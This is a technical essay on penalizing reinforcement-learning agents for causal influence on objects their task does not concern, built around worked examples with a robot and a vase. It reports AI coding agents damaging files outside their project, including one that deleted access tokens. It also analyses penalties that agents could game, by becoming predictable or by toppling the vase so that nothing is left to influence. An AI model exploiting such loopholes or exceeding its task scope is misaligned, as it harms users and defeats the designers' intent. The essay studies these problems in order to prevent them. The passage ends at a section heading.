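# Penalizing an agent's causal influence on objects its task does not concern

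## Side effects, objects and information: the background

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards, a side effect is a change the agent makes to something its task does not concern. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the standard example. A robot has to move a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. The reward depends only on the box, and going round the vase takes longer than going through it, so the robot will probably knock the vase over. The robot does this without malfunctioning, because the reward assigns the same value to a broken vase as to an intact one. An agent that maximizes such a reward will break the vase to save even a little time.

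The behaviour is easy to reproduce. In one experiment in *Towards Socially and Morally Aware RL agent* (2024), a vase stood on the shortest path through a small grid. An agent trained with ordinary Q-learning, which estimates how much reward each action leads to, hit the vase 215 times in 300 evaluation episodes. More training would not have helped, because the problem was the reward. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) points out that even an optimal agent can produce side effects when its reward is incomplete. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) distinguishes this problem from safe exploration, which concerns harmful actions during training, and treats side effects as a matter of reward design, where the aim is to remove the incentive to do harm.

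### Why a list of forbidden acts falls short

Subtracting points for breaking the vase protects only the vase, not the electrical socket the robot might short or the walls it might scrape, and Amodei and colleagues doubt that a designer could identify and penalize every such disruption. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021), in *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, likewise say that the side effects of agents in unstructured environments are hard to foresee at design time. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, say that explicit penalties can be enough in a narrow set of environments, but expect them to require much human input and to scale badly. Both they and Amodei and colleagues relate this problem to the frame problem, an old difficulty in artificial intelligence. A description of what an action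 changes must also cover everything it leaves unchanged, and that list has no natural end.

Software agents now cause harms that no designer would have thought to list. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 207 incidents and exploits in which AI agents harmed computer files. In 42% of the reports, the harm reached outside the project the agent was working on, to system files, users' own files, or secrets such as passwords. One agent, while installing a server, corrupted a settings file and then deleted it, losing every server configuration and access token in it. A blanket ban on touching outside files would not work either, since programs legitimately read user settings and package managers write to shared directories.

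A painting robot and a cleaning robot have different jobs, but both should avoid knocking over furniture. Amodei and colleagues infer from such overlap that a way to prevent side effects in one task might transfer to others.

### Agent, reward and penalty

The usual formal setting is a Markov decision process. At each time step, the agent observes the state s of its environment and chooses an action a. The environment then moves to a next state, with probabilities that depend on s and a, and the agent receives a reward r(s, a). The agent's policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over time, usually with later rewards counting for less.

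Krakovna and colleagues add a special action, the no-op, as a baseline for judging what the agent has done. It has the same effect as switching the agent off for one time step. The no-op is not always harmless, however. Amodei and colleagues note that suddenly doing nothing may be far from passive for a robot carrying a heavy box.

A designer could forbid side effects outright, as a hard constraint. Krakovna and colleagues find this too rigid, and contrast the vase with an omelette. An agent can reach its destination without breaking a vase, at the cost of a little time, but it cannot make an omelette without breaking eggs. A rule against every irreversible change would rule out the omelette however much the user wanted it. They therefore subtract a penalty from the task reward:

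total reward = r(s, a) − β · penalty

The number β sets how heavily the penalty counts against task reward. Suppose that breaking either the vase or the eggs incurs a penalty of 5, that going around the vase reduces task reward by 2, and that making the omelette earns 50. The agent spares the vase only if 5β exceeds 2 and makes the omelette only if 5β is below 50, so β must be between 0.4 and 10 to get both desired results.

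Published side-effect penalties differ in what they measure. Relative reachability penalizes the average loss in the agent's ability to reach states, and attainable utility preservation penalizes changes in how well the agent could pursue a set of auxiliary goals. An influence penalty instead measures the agent's influence on objects in the environment, so the state must be divided into parts.

### The state as a collection of objects

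A factored state is such a state. Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius (2021), in *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, write the set of possible states as a product,

S = S₁ × S₂ × … × S_N,

where each component is the state of one entity, usually an object. In the room with the vase, one component might hold the robot's position, another the position of the box, and a third whether the vase is intact. Factoring is an old device in planning, and it suits rewards well: the reward for a state, as *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) observes, often depends on only certain features of it. An entity whose state the task neither mentions nor needs to change is a task-irrelevant entity.

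Dividing the state into variables makes it possible to define side effects in a way that a program can check. *Focused Skill Discovery* (Colaço Carr, Sun and Allen, 2025) studies skills, which are short learned routines that each have a set of target variables. It defines a skill's side effects as the expected number of non-target variables whose values differ between the skill's start and end. A skill that fetches a hammer and knocks over two cups on the way has two side effects.

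This count includes changes the agent did not cause. If a draught knocks over a third cup in the meantime, the count rises to three. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a proposal for pricing the risks of software agents, defines side effects causally. An action has a side effect if the next state of some designated external component, such as a ledger or a production system, has a different probability distribution under that action than under the no-op, and if the agent cannot freely and instantly reverse the change. This definition excludes the draught's effect, because the draught blows whether or not the agent acts. An influence measure also has to compare what happens under different actions, and information theory offers a unit for that comparison.

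### Measuring dependence in bits

Entropy is the uncertainty about a variable before anyone observes it. Scarlett (2025), in *CS5275 Lecture 8*, builds it up from single events. An event of probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of information, so a certain event carries none and a fair coin landing heads carries one. The entropy of a variable X is the average over its possible values:

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x))

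Suppose a lamp is on when its switch is up and off when its switch is down, and a fair coin sets the switch. The lamp is on half the time, so its entropy is 1 bit.

Kullback–Leibler divergence compares two probability distributions over the same outcomes:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂(P(x)/Q(x))

The divergence between P and Q is zero when they agree and positive otherwise. Someone who cannot see the switch gives the lamp a probability of ½ of being on, while someone who sees the switch up gives it a probability of 1. With the informed distribution as P and the uninformed one as Q, the divergence is 1 · log₂(1/½), or 1 bit. Swapping the two makes the divergence infinite, because the informed observer gives a probability of 0 to an outcome that the uninformed observer gives a probability of ½.

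Mutual information is the reduction in uncertainty about one variable that comes from learning another:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

The conditional entropy H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. Seeing the switch removes all uncertainty about the lamp, so the mutual information is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. Mutual information also equals the average divergence between the distribution of Y given X and the distribution of Y without it. Each switch position gives a divergence of 1 bit, so the average is 1 bit.

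A second switch connects to nothing, and a random timer turns on the lamp beside it half the time. The lamp's entropy is again 1 bit. Looking at the switch doesn't change that uncertainty, so the two distributions are the same and the mutual information is 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

Conditional mutual information, which Weissman (2024), in *Lecture 2*, defines as

I(X; Y | Z) = H(Y | Z) − H(Y | X, Z),

measures the same reduction for an observer who already knows Z. Put a circuit breaker between the working switch and its lamp. With the breaker closed the switch is worth 1 bit, and with it open 0 bits. If the breaker is closed half the time, the conditional mutual information is the average, 0.5 bits. An observer who ignores the breaker gets only about 0.31 bits from the switch, so the condition does real work. For an agent, the natural thing to condition on is the current state, since whether a robot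 arm can move a cup depends on whether it is touching the cup. One can also keep the value for each state separate, instead of averaging, and ask how much the actions matter here and now.

Mutual information is symmetric, meaning the switch and the lamp give the same amount of information about each other, so it cannot be used on its own to tell which is the cause. In the example, the relationship can be interpreted as causal because the coin sets the switch independently of the lamp. Seitzer and colleagues similarly support a causal interpretation by drawing the action at random and conditioning on the full current state.

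Mutual information also has an upper limit, so a switch with two positions can never carry more than 1 bit about anything, whether it controls a lamp or a power station. Scarlett acknowledges that the theory quantifies information "without any regard to significance or importance".

A value of zero can also occur when the agent has changed the object. Colaço Carr and colleagues raise this problem in their criticism of DUSDi, an earlier method that tries to keep skills from affecting the wrong variables by minimizing the mutual information between the two. Suppose every skill of a robot arm knocks over a nearby cup of coffee. The state of the cup then reveals nothing about which skill the arm used, so the mutual information is zero. In two of their three grid worlds, DUSDi skills collected their targets but trampled plants or left the agent covered in mud. The definition avoids this particular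 problem if the no-op is among the alternatives and each alternative has some chance of being chosen. Zero bits then means that, over one time step, every action has the same effect on the object as doing nothing.

### A robot beside a vase

We can work out such quantities by hand in a small example. A robot works for 20 time steps at a bench with three positions in a row. A vase stands on the bench, within reach of all three. The robot has four actions: stay, left, right and push. Left and right move it by one position, or leave it in place if it is at that end of the row. Stay is the no-op. Push leaves the robot where it is and topples the vase with certainty. Nothing else topples the vase, and a toppled vase stays down.

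The state has two components, the robot's position (three values) and the vase (standing or toppled), so there are six states. The task reward depends only on the robot's position, which makes the vase a task-irrelevant entity. Whenever the robot has to wait in place, the stay and push actions earn the same reward. An agent trained on the task reward alone therefore has no reason either to topple the vase or to leave it standing.

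### The case for an influence penalty

Among the remedies that Amodei and colleagues sketch is one that they call "Penalize Influence". They would rather a cleaning robot kept its water bucket out of a room of delicate electronic equipment altogether, whether or not it had any plan to pour the water. Seitzer and colleagues later published a measure of influence for single objects, the conditional mutual information between the agent's action and the object's next state. They used it the other way round, as a bonus that draws a robot towards objects it can move. Reversing the sign, for objects that the task does not concern, gives an influence penalty. Neither paper makes the full argument for such a penalty, but one can reconstruct it from their parts:

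1. Side effects are changes that the agent makes to task-irrelevant entities.
2. The agent can make such changes only through its actions.
3. The influence of those actions on each entity can be measured.
4. Charging the agent for this influence leaves the task achievable.
5. The charge creates no incentive worse than the side effects it prevents.

If all five premises hold, penalizing influence on task-irrelevant entities limits side effects with acceptable drawbacks, and nobody has to list the forbidden acts. The following sections test these premises, some of which are much more secure than others.

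If every change to an irrelevant object counts as a side effect, welcome changes count along with harmful ones. Amodei and colleagues concede that an agent need not avoid a side effect that everyone likes, but they expect side effects to be bad on average because such effects disturb a status quo that may already reflect human preferences.

Seitzer and colleagues call it a "seemingly trivial observation" that an agent affects the world only through its actions. This holds as long as doing nothing counts as an action, as it must in the example of the robot with the heavy box. They list three limitations of their method for measuring an agent's influence: it needs someone to divide the state into entities, it assumes that the agent observes the whole state, and it relies on an accurate model of how actions affect objects.

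Colaço Carr and colleagues offer encouraging evidence, from a related method, for the claim that the task stays achievable. In their MudWorld grid, an agent cannot collect the treasure without getting muddy, so some unwanted change is unavoidable. Only agents whose skills were trained with an explicit penalty for such changes completed the task while leaving few muddy cells behind. They failed when the penalty was set to zero and did slightly worse when it was too heavy. But this penalty applied to changes that had actually occurred. The robot at the bench could topple the vase at any of its 20 steps, so a penalty on influence may apply even if the robot never does so.

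The last premise has the worst precedent, an early and natural idea to penalize any distance between the present state and the initial one. Amodei and colleagues point out that an agent under this penalty would resist every source of change, including the natural evolution of its environment and the actions of other agents. It would avoid breaking the vase but would also have a reason to stop the vase's owner from moving it.

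## How influence on an object is scored and turned into a penalty

An influence penalty needs a number for how much an agent's actions can affect one object at one moment. Seitzer and colleagues call their number causal action influence, or CAI. For the entity with index j, in the current state s, it is

Cⱼ(s) = I(Sⱼ′; A | S = s),

where A is the agent's action and Sⱼ′ is the entity's next state. This influence score is a conditional mutual information with a separate value for each state. It can be high when a robot stands beside a vase and zero when the robot is in another room.

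There are two equivalent ways to compute it. One is to subtract entropies:

Cⱼ(s) = H(Sⱼ′ | s) − H(Sⱼ′ | A, s)

The subtraction removes randomness the agent cannot control. If a vase on a shaky shelf falls half the time whatever the robot does, both terms are 1 bit, so the score is zero.

The other way is to average divergences:

Cⱼ(s) = Σₐ π(a) · D(P(Sⱼ′ | s, a) ‖ P(Sⱼ′ | s))

Here π(a) is the probability of action a, and P(Sⱼ′ | s, a) is the distribution of outcomes for the object under that action. P(Sⱼ′ | s) is the average of these distributions over all actions, weighted by π(a).

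Suppose the robot is at the bench, the vase is standing, and each of the robot's four actions has probability ¼. Only push topples the vase, so the vase falls with probability ¼. The entropy of the vase's next state is ¼ · log₂ 4 + ¾ · log₂(4/3), or 0.811 bits. Knowing the action removes all of that uncertainty, so the score is 0.811 bits. Once the vase has fallen, no action affects it, so the score is 0.

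### When an agent can affect an object

The score comes from a causal model, whose graph represents each variable as a point and has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. The arrows describe what happens when someone sets a variable, which can differ from what one learns by observing it. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with a farmer's lawn sprinkler. Someone who sees that the sprinkler ran for ten minutes learns something about the season, and so about the rain, which also makes the pavement slippery, but someone who sets it to run that long learns nothing about either. Similarly, a robot that pushed vases only during earthquakes would appear to topple vases that the earthquakes had toppled.

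Seitzer and colleagues use a graph with a node for each entity's current state, a node for the action, and a node for each entity's state one time step later. Arrows run from the current states to the action, because the policy chooses actions based on the state. Arrows also run from every current state, and from the action, to every entity's next state. The full graph must include an arrow wherever an interaction is possible, however unlikely, so it has one from the robot's action to the vase even if the robot is usually far from the vase.

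The local causal graph shows what the agent can affect right now. To construct it, we fix the current state and delete every arrow that makes no difference in that state. At the bench, the graph includes the arrow from action to vase while the vase is standing, but not once it is down. Seitzer and colleagues say that the agent is in control of an object in state s if the arrow from action to object remains in the local graph under every policy with full support, meaning one that gives each available action a positive probability.

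They prove two propositions that make this definition measurable. Proposition 1 states that the arrow is present exactly when the object's next state depends statistically on the action, given the current state. Fixing the current state rules out any correlation that arises because both the action and the object respond to it. Within a time step, the only effect is that of the state on the action, so the direct arrow is the only remaining way the action and the object's next state could be related. Conversely, an arrow that is present must produce some dependence, because the local graph leaves out arrows that have no effect.

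By Proposition 2, any policy with full support can be used for the test. If the object's next state depends on the action under some policy, the agent is in control, and the next state also depends on the action under every policy with full support. Dependence means that at least two actions lead to different distributions for the object's next state, and a policy with full support sometimes takes both. So if the test finds no dependence under one such policy, there is none under any policy.

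At the bench, stay and push are two such actions. Every action must have a positive probability because a policy that only moved left and right would reveal no dependence, and the vase would wrongly appear to be out of reach. Pushing once in a thousand steps is enough to reveal the dependence.

Any policy with full support will do, so Seitzer and colleagues choose the simplest one, in which all actions are equally likely. They also choose it because the training data often come from a mixture of older policies, which may be impossible to sample from or evaluate, and using a uniform policy doesn't require knowing them.

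The propositions guarantee only whether the score is zero, not how large it is. That is enough for Seitzer and colleagues to classify states as controlled or not by comparing the score with a threshold. But a penalty also depends on the score's size, which depends on the list of actions. If a designer gives the robot twelve more actions, all harmless gestures, a uniform policy pushes only one time in sixteen, and the score falls from 0.811 to 0.337 bits, although the robot can still topple the vase just as easily. Continuous controls involve a similar but less visible choice, because drawing speeds uniformly gives a different mixture of fast and slow movements than drawing energies uniformly. A penalty weight β that works for one description of the controls may therefore be wrong for another.

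### Why the agent's own policy cannot supply the probabilities

Using the agent's actual action probabilities would create a loophole. It might seem more natural, because harmless actions the agent never takes would then not dilute the score.

Suppose the robot pushes with probability q and otherwise does something harmless. The vase falls with probability q, so the mutual information between action and vase is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability q. This is 0 when q is 0, rises to 1 bit when q is ½, then falls to 0.08 bits when q is 0.99 and to 0 when q is 1. A robot that always topples the vase scores the same as a robot that never touches it, because in both cases the action is known in advance and observing it provides no information. An agent penalized on this quantity could therefore reduce its penalty to zero by becoming predictable, even if its behavior were harmful.

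*Quantifying causal influences* (Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2012) describes a general form of this problem. It shows that conditional mutual information can be zero even when one variable strongly influences another, if the cause is a copy of something already in the condition. The paper instead proposes a measure called causal strength. To measure the strength of an arrow in the causal graph, one cuts the arrow and replaces the cause's input to the effect with random values, drawn from the cause's overall distribution but independent of everything else. The arrow's strength is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original distribution of all the variables and the distribution after the cut.

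Their example is a vaccine that often fails in elderly people, who also ask for it more often. Cutting the arrow from vaccination to infection corresponds to handing out the same number of doses at random, regardless of people's age or whether they want it. The causal strength measures how much this would change the pattern of infections.

Janzing and colleagues prove that causal strength equals the conditional mutual information plus a second term, which is never negative and is zero when the cause is independent of the other causes. For example, a robot might push the vase whenever a lamp is on and stay still whenever it is off, with the lamp on half the time. The lamp determines what the robot does, so the conditional mutual information is zero. After the cut, the vase has a 50% chance of being pushed, whether the lamp is on or off. The real outcome differs from that mixture by 1 bit in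 either case, so the causal strength is 1 bit, all of it from the second term.

Seitzer and colleagues show that their score is a state-by-state version of causal strength when the policy ignores the state, because averaging Cⱼ(s) over states then gives the strength of the arrow from action to object. They take this as a further reason to choose actions uniformly. But causal strength alone does not close the loophole. If a robot pushes in every state, cutting the arrow and feeding in actions drawn from the robot's overall distribution only supplies more pushes, so nothing changes and the causal strength is also zero. The score is protected by using an action distribution with full support, meaning one that covers every possible action.

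Causal strength is easy to confuse with conditional mutual information. In *Towards Causal Model-Based Policy Optimization*, Caron, Mavroudis and Hicks (2025) define "causal information flow" as the conditional mutual information between cause and effect given the effect's other causes. They credit the definition to Janzing and colleagues and treat the quantity as positive whenever an arrow exists. But in the example of the robot that follows the lamp, an arrow exists and the conditional mutual information is zero.

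Their work also shows that measured influence depends on which variables one conditions on. In their example, an agent pulls a lever that operates a door, and a light comes on when the door is open. Given the state of the door, the action and the light are independent, so the flow from action to light is zero. This suits their purpose of stopping an agent from relying on the light as a guide to reward. A side-effect penalty should instead count the light, because an agent that opens the door does switch it on. The influence score would count it, because the score conditions only on the state before the action.

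Robotics research provides evidence that an agent's own behaviour can hide its influence. In *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization*, Bateman, Yin and colleagues (2026) study models that predict, as video, what would happen if a robot took a given action. Models trained only on expert demonstrations tend to ignore the action and show a plausible success regardless. Bateman and colleagues trace this to low conditional mutual information between actions and next states in the demonstrations, and prove that this quantity limits how much a model trained on them can gain from knowing the action.

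The more a task punishes small errors, the less experts can vary their actions, so the influence measured in their demonstrations can be low exactly where the choice of action matters most. An influence penalty based on a skilled agent's own policy would have the same problem. Collecting different data helped a great deal. In one manipulation task, a model trained on 3,000 demonstrations plus 500 episodes chosen for their informative actions followed commands to the robot's arm as well as one trained on 300,000 expert episodes.

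### The but-for test

Seitzer and colleagues arrive at their measure by asking when an action is the cause of an outcome. People often answer by comparing what happened with what would normally have happened without the action. Seitzer and colleagues see two difficulties in programming this comparison. The normal outcome can be hard to compute because it depends on how everyone else in the environment behaves. The comparison also requires knowing what the world would be like without the agent's interference, and some agents may interfere whatever they do.

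The method instead uses the but-for test, which counts an action as a cause of an outcome if a different action would have led to a different outcome. This avoids the need for a special action of doing nothing, but the results can be surprising. For example, suppose a robot arm close to an object moves away from it, and the object stays where it is. The object would have shifted if the arm had moved towards it, so the test counts the movement away as a cause of the object's position.

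By the same reasoning, every action available to the arm is a cause in that situation. Seitzer and colleagues conclude that their approach can only identify whether the agent has influence over the object in the current state, not which actions are causes. A robot at the bench that stays still is a cause of the vase staying upright, much as a driver who keeps to the road is a cause of the pedestrians' survival.

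The influence score therefore measures whether the agent could affect the object, not whether its chosen action did. Janzing and colleagues draw a related distinction between factual influence, which is mutual information computed with the actions that really occur, and potential influence, which is the largest mutual information that any choice of action probabilities could produce. Empowerment is based on the same maximum. The score with uniform actions falls between the two kinds of influence. It covers actions the agent may never take, but it is not maximized over action probabilities. At the bench, that maximum would be 1 bit.

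### Charging for being within reach

In the published method the score is a bonus. Seitzer and colleagues add it to the task reward,

r(s) = r_task(s) + λ · Cⱼ(s),

where j is the object that the robot should learn to handle and λ sets the size of the bonus. The bonus is useful early in training, when a robot with random movements rarely touches anything.

Reversing the sign gives a penalty, and its properties follow from the definitions, not from experiments. Let J be the set of task-irrelevant entities. The state form of the penalty charges the influence score itself:

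r(s, a) − β · Σ Cⱼ(s), summed over the entities j in J

At the bench, the only task-irrelevant entity is the vase. While the vase stands, the robot receives a penalty of 0.811β at every step, whether it stays, moves or pushes.

Within a single step, then, the state form gives the robot no reason to prefer staying to pushing. It can work only by penalizing some positions more than others. If the bench had a fourth position, too far from the vase for a push to reach it, the score there would be zero, and a robot that could wait there would avoid a penalty of 0.811β per step. A robot that stays out of reach cannot push the vase by accident, even if its model of pushing is wrong. Amodei and colleagues wanted something similar when they suggested keeping the water bucket out of the room full of electronics.

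The original bench has no such position, so the robot can stop the penalty only by toppling the vase, which leaves nothing to influence. In this example, the state form favours the side effect it was meant to prevent.

### Charging for the chosen action

One response is to charge different actions differently. *Measuring Sample Path Causal Influences with Relative Entropy* makes a similar point about causal strength: this 2018 paper observes that the measure, as an average, does not show how different realizations can carry different levels of influence. The influence score is also an average, over actions, and one can take it apart. The action form of the penalty charges the single term that belongs to the chosen action:

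D(P(Sⱼ′ | s, a) ‖ P(Sⱼ′ | s))

This measures how far the action's outcome for the object departs from the average outcome over all actions. At the bench, the vase falls with probability ¼ on average. Push makes it fall for certain, so its divergence is log₂(1/¼), or 2 bits. Each of the other three actions leaves the vase standing for certain, compared with an average probability of ¾, so each has a divergence of log₂(1/¾), or 0.415 bits. The mean of the four divergences is (2 + 3 × 0.415)/4, which is again 0.811 bits.

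The action form, which still uses the but-for test, gives push the largest penalty, as it should. It also penalizes harmless actions, because the average outcome includes some chance that the vase falls, and a vase that stays upright differs from that average.

The penalty is always finite because the average includes the chosen action, and so gives a nonzero probability to every outcome that action could produce. With K equally likely actions, the penalty for any of them is at most log₂ K bits. Push reaches this limit, which is 2 bits with four actions. If the designer added the twelve gestures, the penalty for push would be 4 bits.

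Seitzer and colleagues use the same quantity for exploration, but they favor influence instead of penalizing it. Their robot samples several possible actions and tries the one with the largest divergence, so that it experiments with movements likely to affect the object. Two papers from 2025 also score individual actions. In *Reducing Action Space for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Causal Effect Estimation*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025) compute the divergence for the whole next state instead of one object, and average it over the agent's policy. During exploration, they block actions whose values are low compared with those of similar actions, because they consider such actions a waste of time.

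To avoid modelling every possible next state, Liu and colleagues use an equivalent calculation that works backwards from the outcome to the action. It measures how much more probable the action becomes once an observer has seen the outcome. The two calculations give the same results in the bench example. Before looking at the vase, an observer gives push a probability of ¼. Seeing the vase toppled raises this to 1, a fourfold increase, or 2 bits. Seeing it standing rules out push and raises the probability of stay from ¼ to ⅓, which is again 0.415 bits.

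Zhang, Yu and Tsang (2025), in *Causal-Aware Intelligent QoE Optimization for VR Interaction with Adaptive Keyframe Extraction*, apply a per-action score to virtual reality, where an agent divides bandwidth and computing power among several users. They average the divergences over the variables in the state and use the result to weight the actions the agent tries out. They leave out variables that no action can affect, such as where each user is looking. In theory the divergence for these variables is zero, but a neural network may predict slightly different distributions for different actions, which would produce a positive score where there is no influence. The same error could cause an influence penalty to penalize an agent for objects it cannot affect.

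These methods all encourage actions with large effects, so they provide no evidence about agents penalized for such effects. The definition also has a weakness. Suppose the robot has three actions: stay, push, and a nudge that topples the vase half the time. If all three are equally likely, the vase falls half the time on average. The nudge matches this average, so its divergence is zero, while stay and push each have a divergence of 1 bit. The action form would therefore penalize the robot for leaving the vase alone but not for a nudge that may topple it.

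According to a theorem in the paper by Liu and colleagues, an action is a cause of the next state exactly when its divergence is positive. The same example shows that this cannot hold for single actions, since the nudge has a divergence of zero and plainly affects the vase. A low penalty under the action form means that an action is typical of the available actions, and in some sets of actions the typical action is destructive.

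### Comparing the chosen action with doing nothing

The nudge goes unpenalized because the penalty compares it with the wrong baseline. It makes more sense to compare a side effect with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. The no-op form of the penalty does this by measuring how far P(Sⱼ′ | s, a) departs from P(Sⱼ′ | s, no-op). The proposal for pricing the risks of software agents, described earlier, defines side effects by a difference between the same two distributions, which the no-op form quantifies.

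At the bench, stay is the no-op. Left and right have the same effect on the vase as staying, so all three actions have a penalty of zero. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of push from the no-op is infinite, because push gives a toppled vase a probability of 1 and the no-op gives it a probability of zero. Swapping the two distributions also gives an infinite divergence, because push gives a standing vase a probability of zero. In the original order, the penalty would be infinite even if push toppled the vase only once in a million attempts. No finite task reward could outweigh it, so the penalty would become an absolute prohibition, of the kind that would also stop an agent from breaking eggs to make an omelette.

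Total variation distance avoids the infinity. For two distributions P and Q over the same outcomes, it is

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

The distance between the two distributions is 0 when they are the same and 1 when they have no outcome in common. For push, the probabilities of a toppled vase and of a standing vase each differ by 1, so the distance is ½ · (1 + 1) = 1. The no-op form therefore penalizes stay, left and right by 0, the nudge by ½ and push by 1.

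For an object with only two possible states, this distance equals the size of the average causal effect, a standard measure in statistics. The average causal effect is the probability of an outcome when someone sets the cause to one value, minus its probability when someone sets the cause to the other. Janzing and colleagues reject this measure for general use because averaging over circumstances can conceal an influence. Their example works like a hall lamp with two switches, where flipping either one changes the lamp. If the second switch is up or down at random, the lamp is on half the time however the first is set, so the first switch's average effect is zero. Yet once the second switch's position is known, the first determines whether the lamp is on. The no-op form avoids this problem because it makes its comparison within one fully specified state.

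The no-op form compares two particular actions and does not use the probabilities of choosing them, so it is no longer mutual information. Adding harmless gestures to the list of actions changes none of its values, and a robot that always pushes cannot avoid the penalty by being predictable. Janzing and colleagues mention a similar kind of causal analysis, which compares taking a drug with the reference condition of not taking it. They did not base their own measure on one specific comparison because they wanted to treat all values of the cause alike. Treating them differently makes sense for a side-effect penalty, because doing nothing has a special status in judging what an agent is responsible for.

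The no-op form uses a different measure but is still linked to control. If every action has the same effect on the object as the no-op, the object's next state doesn't depend on the action, and the influence score is zero. If some action has a different effect, the score is positive. So the no-op form penalizes at least one action exactly when the agent is in control of the object, and it penalizes only the actions whose effect differs from the no-op's.

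This all depends on a suitable no-op, the assumption Seitzer and colleagues wanted to avoid. Suppose switching off the robot makes it drop the heavy box onto a vase. The no-op then breaks the vase. Holding on to the box differs from that outcome as much as possible, so it would receive a penalty of 1, while dropping the box would receive none. The designer could choose another reference action, such as keeping a firm grip, but would then have to decide in advance what safe inactivity looks like for each kind of robot and each situation. The comparison also restarts from the current state at each step, as with the stepwise inaction baseline in relative reachability.

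### A push that sometimes fails

The three forms also respond differently to uncertain effects. If push, one of the four actions at the bench, topples the vase only half the time, then with uniform actions the vase falls with probability ⅛, and the entropy of its next state is 0.544 bits. Knowing the action no longer removes all the uncertainty, because the result of a push still has 1 bit of entropy. The robot pushes a quarter of the time, so 0.25 bits remain on average, and the influence score is 0.544 − 0.25, or 0.294 bits.

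| Charge for one step beside the standing vase | Reliable push: stay, left or right | Reliable push: push | Unreliable push: stay, left or right | Unreliable push: push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State form (bits) | 0.811 | 0.811 | 0.294 | 0.294 |
| Action form (bits) | 0.415 | 2 | 0.193 | 0.596 |
| No-op form (total variation distance) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Halving the chance that the vase falls halves the penalty for push under the no-op form. The penalty drops further under the information-based forms, by almost two thirds under the state form and about 70% under the action form. An agent choosing between one certain push and two half-reliable ones would therefore face very different penalties under the different forms.

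Another option is to compute the penalty from the outcome that actually occurs, as the logarithm of the ratio between that outcome's probability under the chosen action and its average probability. This is a version of pointwise mutual information, which *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes can be negative for particular events even though its average cannot. If the unreliable push topples the vase, the penalty is log₂(0.5/0.125), or 2 bits. If the push fails, the penalty is log₂(0.5/0.875), or about −0.81 bits. The robot would then be rewarded for trying to topple the vase and failing, although the average penalty for a push would still be 0.596 bits.

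## Why bits of influence do not measure harm

When Amodei and colleagues proposed penalizing influence in 2016, the score for single objects did not yet exist. They had an older quantity in mind, empowerment, which is the largest mutual information an agent could achieve between its actions and the future state. For an agent in state s, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, define it as

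E(s) = max I(S′; A | S = s),

where A is a sequence of n actions and S′ is the state after the last one. The maximum runs over all ways of assigning probabilities to the sequences. Like the influence score, empowerment concerns what the agent could do, not what it does. But it can look many steps ahead, and it usually covers the whole state instead of one object.

When the outcome of every action is certain, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach in n steps. The robot at the bench can reach all six of its states within three steps, so its empowerment is log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits. Once the vase has fallen, the robot can reach only three states, and its empowerment drops by exactly 1 bit, to log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) let the designer choose which components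 of the state count. If only the vase counts, the robot's empowerment is 1 bit while the vase stands and 0 bits once it has fallen.

Researchers usually reward agents for empowerment. Amodei and colleagues mention agents that learned to avoid walls and pick up keys this way, since an agent with a key can soon affect the world outside its room. They proposed subtracting empowerment from the reward instead.

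### Charging for an opportunity

The bucket of water among the electronics is the best argument for penalizing influence. A penalty for damaged electronics would not keep the bucket out of the room, because carrying water past a computer does not damage it. A penalty on influence could keep the bucket out, and so remove the risk that the robot trips and spills the water. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) gives the general intuition that an agent with more control tends to have larger side effects.

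They also object that empowerment is "inappropriately sensitive to the action encoding". Adding harmless gestures to the robot's list of actions lowers the influence score but leaves empowerment unchanged, because empowerment is a maximum over action distributions, including those that give the gestures a probability of zero. But splitting an action can lower empowerment. If the designer replaces push with two commands, one to reach out and one to shove, no single command topples the vase, and the robot's one-step empowerment over it falls from 1 bit to 0.

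Changing the number of steps considered can change the measured influence just as abruptly. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) calls empowerment "discontinuously sensitive to the arbitrary choice of horizon". On the bench with a fourth position, a robot in that position is out of reach of the vase. It has no power over the vase within one step, but has the full 1 bit within two, because it can move back and then push. The influence score always uses a horizon of one step, but the length of that step is still an arbitrary choice. A robot that receives a new command every hundredth of a second can hardly topple anything within one step.

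### One bit for a million houses

Amodei and colleagues raised a more basic objection to their own proposal. Empowerment measures how precisely an agent controls its environment, not how much the agent changes it. They imagine an agent that can choose whether to press a button that cuts the power to a million houses. Like the switch with two positions, the button carries at most 1 bit.

A robot that can put a pen down in any of 1,024 distinguishable places on a desk has log₂ 1,024, or 10 bits, of empowerment over the pen. Under a penalty per bit, it would be penalized ten times as much for access to the pen as for access to the button. Amodei and colleagues also describe the opposite error, in which an agent's empowerment rises to the maximum because an observer takes notes on its actions, although little else has changed.

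An influence penalty adds up scores over separate entities, so it could better reflect the harm done by a button that cuts power to a million houses. If the state has a component for each house's electricity supply, the agent has 1 bit of influence over each, and the sum is a million bits. But if one component represents the whole grid, the sum is 1 bit, even though the power cut is the same. Even with separate components, a hospital's supply would count no more than an empty garage's.

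The no-op form is capped in the same way, although it uses total variation distance instead of bits. That distance never exceeds 1, so an action certain to break a vase and an action certain to black out a power grid both incur a penalty of 1 if the vase and the grid each count as a single entity.

### Destroying the vase to escape the penalty

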